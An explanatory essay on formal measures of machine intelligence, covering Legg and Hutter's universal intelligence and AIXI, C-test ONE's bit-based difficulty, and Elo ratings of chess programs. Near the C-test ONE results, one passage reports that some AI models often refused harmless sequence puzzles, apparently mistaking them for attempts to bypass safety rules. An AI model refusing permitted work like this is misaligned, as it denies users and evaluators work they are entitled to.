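intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−complexity) × expected reward

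### The formula term by term

An agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. In each round, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the chance of each possible observation and reward, so the environment can include random events such as coin flips and dice rolls.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar for guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing two is right 81% of the time, and a good learner would notice this and switch to two.

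The reward works like food in an experiment with rats. It shows the agent what to aim for, so the tester doesn't have to explain the task in words. Almost any problem fits this format. In chess, for example, the environment could give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

The expected reward is the total that the agent earns on average, but which agent earns more can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds, the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the first has 900 and the second has 936. To avoid picking a stopping point, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How much early rewards matter then depends on the environment.

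An environment's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest program on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. They couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many.

They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both answers fit the four numbers, so a tester marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

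A reasonable guess can still fail in a particular case. Suppose a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He gives you the note if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person will be saying yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. Someone less intelligent, who hadn't noticed the pattern, might survive. The measure allows for this by giving the game less weight than the same game without the special rule, because the rule makes the program longer.

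An environment can be complex without being difficult. For example, an environment with very complicated behaviour is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

### From random moves to AIXI

The weights make a specialist score badly. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits, playing it perfectly adds less than 10^−300 to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter therefore rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that records the average reward after each action and usually repeats the action with the highest average. That program can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

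Agents with more memory or foresight do better still. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down and gets a larger reward. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. It considers every computable environment that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives each a starting weight of 2^(−complexity), and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out this calculation.

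Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, and every agent scores above 0, because other environments always give some. The agent with the lowest possible score is one that tries to get as little reward as possible, which Leike and Hutter (2015) call AIXI's twin sister in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. With a suitable reference machine, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. With that machine, a score of 0.4 is worse than random, so an agent that scores 0.8 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 0.4.

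This definition doesn't refer to humans. Scores are shares of the available reward, the environments come from a list of all programs, and each environment generates its own rewards. The best human has a place on the scale like any other agent, and the scale works the same way above that point. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

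### A ranking that depends on the machine

The reference machine is a weak point because program length depends on the language. A task that takes three bits to describe in one language may take six in another. Suppose agent X earns 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B, while agent Y earns 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. For simplicity, we ignore all other environments.

| | Complexity of A | Complexity of B | Score of X | Score of Y |
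| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reference machine | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| Second reference machine | 6 bits | 2 bits | 0.064 | 0.205 |

On the first machine, A has a weight of 1/8 and B a weight of 1/32, so X scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or 0.119. On the second, the weights are 1/64 and 1/4, and Y is far ahead, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of universal machine usually makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program for anything. An extra 100 bits hardly matters when compressing a million-bit file. But complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so if translation takes up to 100 bits in each direction, the weight of one environment relative to another can change by a factor of as much as 2^200, or about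 10^60.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank against each other. They proposed using only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents.

Hutter and Jan Leike later showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect scores. They proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also proved that an AIXI agent designed for one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another.

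An extreme case illustrates the second kind of result. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if an agent's first move is the same as AIXI's, and full reward forever if it is any other move. Some reference machine assigns this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999.

A bad reference machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Suppose AIXI starts out almost certain that it will never get another reward if it does anything but sit still. As long as it expects a little reward for sitting still, it will do so, and it will never find out whether the threat was real. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior (a prior is the set of weights that an agent starts with). A program that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem, because it sees the right answer whatever it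 predicted. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that prediction and compression work with any reference machine, but no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

It is hard to say what would make a machine natural, which weakens the objection that nobody would choose one as strange as these. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. One could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and a short translator may not guarantee much. By their figures, a program for an ordinary machine needs only about ten extra bits to run on a dogmatic one that keeps AIXI sitting still whenever sitting still promises a reward above 0.001. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines mathematically by how easily each can simulate the others, but the calculation has no solution.

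Dominance, which allowed some ability profiles to be ranked without weights, can't rank agents here, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment brings both to the point where they differ, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for the second's, and another environment does the reverse.

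### No free lunch

Leaving out the weights would be worse. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems if the problems are weighted evenly enough. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, explains that people often misread these theorems as proof that research on general methods is futile. The theorems apply only if, roughly, a problem and its opposite are equally likely.

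For example, suppose the task is to predict the third digit of a three-digit binary sequence from the first two. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every rule is right for four of them, including "repeat the second digit" and "switch to the other digit". Now suppose that 000 and 111, the simplest sequences, each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six each have 1/12. Repeating is then right two-thirds of the time, and switching one-third.

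Legg and Hutter's answer to the theorems is that their measure doesn't weight environments equally. Hernández-Orallo adds that favouring simple problems is plausible, because real problems come from physical laws and living creatures rather than random digits. This means the world has patterns, and an agent that looks for them should do better than one that doesn't.

This is a good answer to the theorems, but it makes the choice of weights more important. No agent is more intelligent than another when the weights are equal, and Leike and Hutter showed that when they are unequal, which agents are more intelligent depends on the weights. Occam's razor favors simple environments but doesn't specify the language in which they have to be simple. Averaging over all tasks requires choosing a prior over them, and mathematics alone doesn't supply one.

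### Other objections

Like Chollet's formula, this one relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate a score exactly. Legg and Hutter compare their measure to the definition of a random sequence, which is roughly a sequence with no pattern. That definition is useful even though statisticians can only test for some patterns, because if they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Likewise, a practical test of intelligence can approximate the ideal, for instance by counting a program's running time as well as its length, which makes complexity computable.

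Some critics object that reward has to come from outside the agent, although the universe provides no rewards. In people, pain and pleasure come from inside. Legg and Hutter agree that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they make reward part of the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward could simply set it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. This works in mathematics, but an examiner testing a person or a monkey still has to find a reward the subject wants.

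The formula also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. An agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention limited resources, but the two think including them is a mistake. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

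They take the same view of an agent that looks up every move in a table. Leike and Hutter proved that such an agent could score arbitrarily close to AIXI if its table stored AIXI's moves for enough opening rounds. Nobody could compile the table, but Chollet would object in principle to giving it a high score, since he counts stored answers as prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter's measure does reward fast learning in one sense, because an agent that finds a good strategy in fewer rounds loses less reward while learning.

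Michael Timothy Bennett raises a more philosophical objection in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. He argues that software has no behaviour apart from what runs it. The same string of bits might play chess on one computer and do nothing on another, so it makes no sense to call the string itself intelligent. A defender can answer that the formula scores actions, whatever produces them, so the score belongs to the program and its hardware together. This seems right, but it means that an AI model's score applies to the model running on a particular system.

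### A test made of random programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate environments by writing programs at random. Short programs come up more often than long ones, at the rate the weights require, so averaging the reward over a large sample estimates the weighted sum without calculating complexity.

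The AIQ test's reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth added to produce random values. Each program takes the agent's action as input. The first symbol it outputs becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. The test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a round. A random bit determines whether the test reverses the sign of all the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

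Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the expected order. From lowest score to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan each move consistently raised its score. It lost its lead in shorter runs because it learns slowly.

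The order is encouraging but weak evidence, because anyone could have predicted it, and a test that gave a very different order would probably have a bug. All six agents were also far below human level in most respects. The main worry about the measure was the choice of reference machine, and Legg and Veness tried only one, BF. They varied its details, such as the number of symbols and the order of reward and observation, and the results stayed much the same. They describe this as a single data point, though they take some comfort in BF being the first machine they tried.

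Legg and Veness also say that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour tasks with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. BF favours small abstract puzzles, and almost 40% of the programs in its distribution had ten symbols or fewer. For an agent that has to work in the real world, Legg and Veness think the best complex machine would resemble the real world, so that each challenge was as likely in the test as in life. That is sensible, but someone would have to decide which parts of the world to include, and would probably choose the parts that matter to people.

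### Twenty people and a simple learning program

None of the AIQ results include people. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, gave the same tasks to people and to Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. The study used a prototype from a project in Valencia that aimed to test any kind of intelligent system.

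Each test had seven exercises, set in worlds of three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, and the subject got a positive reward for sharing a cell with Good and a negative one for sharing a cell with Evil. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, so random moves would average about zero. The subjects had 20 moves in the smallest world and 80 in the largest. Nobody told the human subjects about Good and Evil. They saw coloured cells and symbols, and knew only that they should collect as much reward as possible.

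The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and professors from a university department. They averaged 0.237, and Q-learning averaged 0.259 on the same exercises. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 140 exercises each, the margin of error is only about 0.03, so people can't have had much of an advantage on these tasks. Both scores fell as the patterns got harder, though the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for Q-learning (−0.44).

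Insa Cabrera doesn't consider Q-learning very intelligent at all. He concludes that the test failed to put people and machines on one scale, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a professor.

Several things may explain this. Most of the people said they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and many found the colours of the cells distracting. Q-learning received a list of who was in which cell, and Insa Cabrera had tried 400 combinations of settings to find the best ones for it. In a separate experiment with one eight-cell world, a fixed rule of following Good whenever possible averaged about 0.5. The exercises may therefore have mainly measured how quickly a subject worked out what the task was.

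Legg and Veness blame the environments. The prototype used small worlds with random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people, instead of drawing environments from all possible programs. Insa Cabrera suspects a deeper problem in the preference for simple environments itself. If short programs get most of the weight, a test will almost never include other agents worth cooperating with, or tasks where a lesson from one exercise helps with the next. He thinks human intelligence shows in those situations. Q-learning did worse when he added other agents to its worlds.

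But the test may also have been roughly right, and people may be mediocre at finding short patterns in meaningless symbols. Legg and Hutter suggested something similar in 2007. Insa Cabrera rejects this explanation because he assumes that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. Nearly everyone would agree with him, but he is then checking the measure against a ranking people already accept, even though the formula doesn't refer to humans. This check isn't possible above the human range, where no such ranking exists.

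## Difficulty counted in bits: the C-test and its successors

Legg and Hutter used program length to decide how much each task counts. Program length can also measure how hard a single task is, even one that nobody has solved.

Multiplying 1, 2, 3 and so on by 7 and reversing the digits of each result gives 7, 41, 12, 82, 53, 24. A child can do this, but someone who sees only the six numbers may struggle to predict that 94 comes next. The examiner has the easier job because they start from the rule and can mark the answer by running it one step further. With a complicated enough rule, an examiner can set and mark a problem that they could not have solved themselves.

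The examiner still needs a unit of difficulty. Test results can't supply one for a problem that everyone fails, but the rule might.

### How long a blind search would take

Suppose the rule is a 10-bit program that takes about 1,000 steps to produce the sequence. There are 1,024 programs of that length, so a solver could find the right one by running each for 1,000 steps, which takes at most about a million steps in total. But a solver doesn't know the length or running time in advance. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that doesn't need this information. It runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It finds the rule after at most about 2^length × running time steps.

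Levin's complexity is the logarithm of this number, for whichever program makes it smallest:

complexity = length in bits + log₂(running time)

The program in the example has a complexity of 10 + 10, or 20 bits. Each additional bit doubles the longest possible search, so ten more bits multiply it by about a thousand.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable. Once a search has found a program with a complexity of 30 bits, it can drop any other program that has run for 2^30 steps, because its running time alone adds 30 bits. But the number is only an upper limit on the search, since someone who has seen digit-reversal puzzles before will solve the one above much sooner.

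### Letter series with one right answer

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built a test on this idea, the C-test (C for comprehension). They used short programs for a very simple simulated computer to generate series of letters, and rated the difficulty of each series by the simplest program that produced it. *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a 2007 survey, identified no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. According to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), the series looked much like those in ordinary IQ tests, so the researchers could give them to people.

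A series can have more than one sensible continuation. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is "the nth letter n times", the next letter is c. If it is "one a, then each later letter twice", the next letter is d. The two rules are about equally long, so the C-test leaves this series out. It keeps a series only if all the shortest and nearly shortest programs give the same next letter, a condition that Hernández-Orallo calls unquestionability. The formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 would not disqualify that series, because the formula is much longer than "add 2".

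As Legg and Hutter note, this condition also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. If one rule is far shorter than the alternatives on one machine, it will probably be the shortest on similar machines too. The difficulty in bits can still change, but only by a limited amount if each machine can simulate the other while slowing down by at most a fixed factor. Taking eight times as many steps adds 3 bits to the running-time term, whereas squaring the number of steps doubles that term, so the difference has no fixed limit.

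In the 1998 test, the examiner loses much of their advantage because they have to carry out largely the same search as the person taking the test. To establish that a series has a difficulty of 60 bits, for example, the examiner has to rule out every simpler program, which could take about 2^60 (a billion billion) steps.

### SuperARC and the zeros

Hector Zenil's group returned to the idea in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Zenil told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, that he takes superintelligence to mean flawless skill at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, gave language models 100 binary and 90 integer sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They sorted the correct answers into three types and weighted them very differently:

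score = real formulas + (lists of positions) / 10 + (copies) / 100

Each term is the share of answers of that type, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how well those answers compress the sequence. A list only gives the positions of the 1s, and a copy just prints the sequence.

On the binary sequences, the best language model was ChatGPT-4.5, which scored 0.042 out of 1. Its answers were all correct, but each was a list of positions. Several models that copied every sequence scored about 0.008. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero because all their answers were wrong.

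Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can get worse at algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. I am wary of that conclusion because a model that can write working software can surely copy a short string of digits. The newer models may have attempted real formulas and failed, or given their answers in a format the marking didn't handle.

The group's own method, which looks for small programs that generate pieces of a sequence and joins them together, gets the perfect score of 1.000 by design. The group also uses this method to rate how well the language models' answers compress, so the models are rated by the method they are compared against. The group acknowledges that its estimates depend on how it cuts a sequence into pieces and become less reliable for long sequences.

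Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC for using a fixed list of mostly binary sequences and for including sequences that can reasonably be continued in more than one way. The second objection matters for the group's separate experiments on predicting the next digit. It matters less for the main score, because a formula that reproduces the sequence is correct whatever it predicts next. He is not surprised that models print binary strings back.

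Hernández-Orallo and Zenil's group also disagree about how a test should treat prior knowledge. The models did better on the integer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memorised formulas and left those sequences out of the main ranking. Hernández-Orallo thinks a test should allow for shared culture instead of trying to remove it.

### A language model as the reference machine

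His new test, C-test ONE, replaces the simple simulated computer with a small language model. The programs are instructions in plain English, such as "the months backwards". The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can run on a single modest graphics card.

A program's length in bits depends on the probability Qwen gives its words. If Qwen gives a phrase a probability of 1 in 1,024, the phrase is 10 bits long. This fits Levin's idea of search, because at most 1,024 phrases can each have a probability that high, so a solver who tried the most likely phrases first would reach this one within 1,024 attempts. Running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that Qwen produces before finishing the answer.

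Qwen also receives the first terms of the sequence before it rates the program, so a hint only has to supply what those terms don't show. If Qwen can continue the sequence without a hint, the difficulty is just the logarithm of the running time, often about 8 to 13 bits.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash composed the items, one of which began with the theme of Michelin stars. The model wrote a rule that takes a star rating, a basic taste and a day of the week in turn, so the sequence starts with "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The next two tastes are salty and bitter, and the ratings go back to one after three stars.

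Gemini then ran the rule again without seeing the first result, to check that it always gave the same sequence. Next it looked for shorter ways to state the rule and for rival rules. The shortest statement of the rule was 131.5 bits long. A rival disqualifies an item if it is no more than 20.6 bits longer than that. This margin is the length of the shortest phrase for adding an exception to a rule. After five terms, "repeat these five terms" was only 138.9 bits long, so five terms were not enough. After thirteen, the shortest rival was 165 bits long, and the item passed.

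Finally, Qwen had to continue the sequence when given a hint or a full rule. "Basic tastes" failed because Qwen returned to "sweet" after the four tastes shown. "5 basic tastes" worked, taking 31.6 bits, and Qwen used 1,184 tokens, so the item's difficulty is 31.6 + log₂(1,184), or 41.8 bits.

Each check removed some items:

| Stage | Requirement | Items left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | Gemini writes a rule and its sequence | 151 |
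| Validation | Gemini gets the same sequence when it runs the rule again | 107 |
| Rivals | No rule of similar cost predicts a different continuation | 71 |
| Certification | Qwen can continue the sequence when given a hint or a rule | 51 |

Twelve language models then took the test. Each saw the opening terms of an item and had three attempts to give the next five, all of which had to be correct. On the Michelin item, 14 of the 36 attempts succeeded. The most common mistake was to return to "sweet" where "umami" belongs. People who learned at school that there are four basic tastes might well do the same, so this item may have more than one reasonable answer.

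The hardest items show how difficult a test a weak examiner can set. One item, with a difficulty of 303 bits, is a sequence in which each term is the name of a snooker ball and a number: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71, blue 81. For the fourth number, the rule multiplies 4 by the value of the brown ball, which is also 4, and squares the result to get 256. It then adds the digits to get 13, adds 4 to get 17, and reverses the digits to get 71. An even result would be halved. Anyone with a pencil can apply this rule, and so can Qwen when it is given the whole rule. But none of the twelve models found the right continuation in 36 attempts, although they saw 60 terms.

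On Epoch's scale, a problem that no model has solved has no finite best-fitting difficulty. C-test ONE gives such a problem a number before anyone takes the test, and the number doesn't change when new models arrive. This is an advantage above the human range if the number does measure difficulty.

### What the bits predict

Across the 51 certified items, the correlation between difficulty and the models' success was −0.79. This is strong, but the items range from about 8 to 380 bits, and Qwen could continue many of the easy sequences without help. For the six strongest models on the harder half of the items, the correlation was −0.48.

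Simpler measures do nearly as well overall. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule correlated with success at −0.68, though at only −0.31 for the strongest models on the harder half. Leaving out running time, the part that Levin added, made almost no difference to the correlation, which was −0.78 without it. Even a running time of a million tokens would add only 20 bits. Hernández-Orallo keeps it for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in longer tasks.

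According to the published curves, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, has an ability of about 160 bits, meaning that it should solve half the items of that difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an ability of about 87 bits. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability correlated with index score at 0.76. The sample is small, but it is encouraging that a test made of sequence puzzles ranks the models in roughly the same order as dozens of benchmarks do.

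GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate was below one third on items with difficulties from 190 to 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls this range the model's "supraintelligence window", where a stronger model would have room to do better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only two of the ten items in this range in most of its attempts. That is a rate of 20%, with a margin of error from 3% to 56%, so its true success rate there could well be above one third. GPT-6 Astra did not take the test.

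Some of the other scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic's models often refused to answer, perhaps because the stranger sequences looked like attempts to bypass their safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass a refused question to a second model. He estimates that the second model gave about two-fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

### Is it a ratio scale?

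Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale, with a true zero that doesn't depend on any population. He tested this by measuring the twelve models' abilities again with two other small reference models, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The abilities on the three scales should be proportional if the scales share a zero, and should also differ by a fixed offset if they don't, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

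The abilities measured on the three scales were close to proportional. Those measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and the offsets between the scales were at most 7 bits, too small to distinguish from zero. But two very weak models had abilities near zero on every scale, which kept the fitted lines close to the origin. Without those models, the offsets were still compatible with zero, but the margins of error were wider.

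The theory gives less reason to expect a true zero, because the logarithm of running time depends on what counts as a step. If we counted characters instead of tokens, at about four characters per token, every item would gain 2 bits, and a ratio of 20 bits to 10 would become 22 to 12. The zero is therefore partly a convention, though the shift hardly matters for an ability of 160 bits. Changing the reference machine can also add a constant to program lengths, as with Kolmogorov complexity.

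Difficulty differs between models far more on individual items than on average. In one item, each term is a month spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered: yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Its difficulty is 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, which could continue it from the hint "Month names reversed", but 114 bits for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning, which both needed the whole rule. Another item has a difficulty of 97 bits for Qwen3-14B but only 12 for Phi-4-reasoning, which could continue it without a hint. If the models differed only in their unit, every item's difficulty would change by the same factor from one model to another.

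It is also unclear what a ratio of abilities would mean. In Levin's search, a problem with a difficulty of 160 bits takes 2^80 times as many steps as one of 80 bits, not twice as many. The gap of 73 bits between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 would correspond to a search about 10^22 times as long, and nobody believes that GPT-5.6 Sol does that much more computing. The models evidently find rules by noticing clues, which is much faster than a blind search. Hernández-Orallo leaves comparing the bits with the computing power that models actually use to future work.

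### Hard to state, but perhaps easy to solve

An item's difficulty is the number of bits in the shortest description that someone found and tried. For the item with the months, "Months reversed" would have taken slightly fewer bits than the winning hint and might have worked, but the search didn't include it. That error is only a bit or two. On harder items, missing a shorter description could overstate the difficulty by far more, and a cleverer subject is more likely to find that description.

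This happened with an item rated at 201 bits. Its rule keeps two numbers, repeatedly doubles the smaller one, wraps round at 118 and prints the matching chemical elements. Qwen needed the full algorithm and more than 10,000 tokens to continue it. But in the 60 visible terms, each block of eight elements appeared twice in a row, so a subject could copy the next five terms from the previous block without finding the rule. Claude Sonnet 5 got the item right three times out of three, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a higher ability on the scale, got it wrong every time.

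If a future model solves most of the items above 300 bits, we therefore won't know from the score alone whether the model is extremely capable or the items were easier than their ratings. An examiner could reduce this doubt by searching longer for shortcuts, but that would bring back part of the work the method was meant to avoid.

The reference model can't be arbitrarily weak either, because it has to be able to follow the rule once it has been given it. The hardest item that Qwen3-8B could certify was 190 bits on its own scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate on that scale never fell as low as one third. A test for much stronger systems may therefore need a stronger reference model, which would change the number of bits assigned to each item.

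### The human part of the ruler

People do very little of the work in C-test ONE. Gemini chooses the themes and writes the rules, and a program calculates the difficulty in bits without using human success rates or working times. Gemini then marks the answers against a continuation it already has. It occasionally makes marking mistakes, such as giving full marks to a wrong answer on the item about elements, but a simple comparison of the five terms would catch most of them.

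Human culture affects this measure. "5 basic tastes" takes few bits because people often write about basic tastes, and Qwen learned its probabilities from their writing. The same phrase could take many more bits under a language model trained on different texts. The themes are also in English and mostly Western, so a visitor from another planet might be brilliant at finding patterns and still fail the Michelin item. The three reference models rank the twelve test-takers in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.92 to 0.99, but all fifteen models learned from human text.

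Hernández-Orallo accepts this bias in order to have a measure that means something to people, and suggests that other languages and cultures could have their own versions. The test also consists only of sequences, so it doesn't cover tasks that require acting, exploring or dealing with others. He proposes small games as a next step. The results so far come from a single-author preprint, though he has published the code and the items.

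He also didn't test any people. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate drops below one third at 190 bits, and nobody knows at what difficulty a good human puzzle-solver with a pencil and a week to work would drop to the same rate.

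## Contests and open problems: scores with no human ceiling

Unlike a set of puzzles, a contest between two players doesn't need an examiner to work out how hard it is, because the difficulty comes from the opponent and rises with the opponent's strength. Chess players have rated one another on this principle since about 1960, and the method kept working after computers overtook the best human players.

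### Chess beyond the world champion

The physicist Arpad Elo gave the rating system its name and its formula. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(own rating − opponent's rating) / 400))

This is the logistic model again, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and a different unit.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
| --- | --- |
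| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

At a gap of 800 points the exponent is −2, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.01, or 0.99. The weaker player should get about one point in a hundred games. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 10 for top players.

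Magnus Carlsen headed the December 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE, with a rating of 2804. That put him 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, as Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) reports. CCRL (2026), a project whose testers play chess programs against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Stockfish would be 988 points ahead and should average 0.997 points per game against Carlsen.

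But the two numbers come from separate pools of players. CCRL calculated its list from nearly two million games, all between programs. Like any logistic scale, the list has no fixed zero, so these games can't show where a person belongs on it. The only direct link is games between people and programs, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s. Programs from that time can play later ones, and so on in a chain up to Stockfish, but an error in any link shifts every rating above it.

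New games between people and chess programs would do little to measure the gap between them. Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 points to 2 in 2006, and leading players have had little reason to face the best programs on equal terms since. If Stockfish were 800 rating points ahead of Carlsen, he should score about one point in 100 games, and if it were 1,000 ahead, about one in 300. It would take hundreds of games to distinguish the two gaps. Stockfish could start without a knight to make the games closer, but then someone would have to decide how many rating points a knight is worth.

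FIDE has also had trouble with wide rating gaps between people. It used to treat any gap above 400 points as 400, so a top player gained 0.8 points for beating even a very weak opponent. It changed the rule in October 2025. Nakamura then scored 5½ out of 6 at a festival in Canada and lost 3.4 rating points, according to Sportal.bg's *Винсент Каймер за първи път влезе в топ 5 на световната ранглиста* (2025). With a multiplier of 10, his expected score was 5.84.

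A program's rating also depends on which rating list is used. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4103 for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. If that list shared a scale with the ordinary one, Stockfish 18 should score 86% against Stockfish 17.1, an implausibly large jump from one release to the next. Ratings also depend on hardware and thinking time. CCRL adjusts its time limits to the speed of one Intel processor (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*), so each rating applies to a program with a given amount of computing.

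### Why draws squeeze the top

The best programs draw most of their games with each other. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) lists the results of a January 2026 version of Stockfish over 27,000 games. It won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705, for a score of 64%. By Elo's formula, that makes it about 100 points stronger than its average opponent. Without the draws, its score would be 87% and its lead about 327 points.

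Most experts think chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If they are right, there is a limit to how far ahead any player can get. Suppose a program loses one game in 50 to a perfect player and draws the rest. The perfect player scores 51%, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 rating points. Greater intelligence could not widen that lead, because the program already draws almost every game. Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from positions that favour one side and having each player take both sides, but the games then no longer test play from the normal starting position.

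In 2011 the computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth tried rating chess players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. A strong chess program evaluates the possible moves in each position. A statistical model then estimates how finely and how consistently the player distinguishes good moves from slightly worse ones. Regan and Haworth fitted the model to tournament games by people with known Elo ratings to convert move quality into a rating. They found little or no inflation in ratings over the decades.

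Rating chess players by the quality of their moves gets information even from a drawn game, and it could compare a person with a program that they never played. But the program that judges the moves has to be much stronger than the player. No such judge exists for the best program in the world, except in positions with seven pieces or fewer, where computers have worked out the result of perfect play. Ratings far above Carlsen's would also rely on extending a curve fitted to human games.

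Chess is the clearest case of measurement past the human range. The rules determine who won, the opponents provide the difficulty, and the scale continues above the best human as long as programs can still beat one another. But the scale measures skill at only one game, and the chess program Stockfish can't do anything else.

### A quiz without an answer key

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest that covers more than one game. It argues that human examiners may not know which tasks are both hard enough for a superhuman system and possible to check, so the systems should set tasks for each other.

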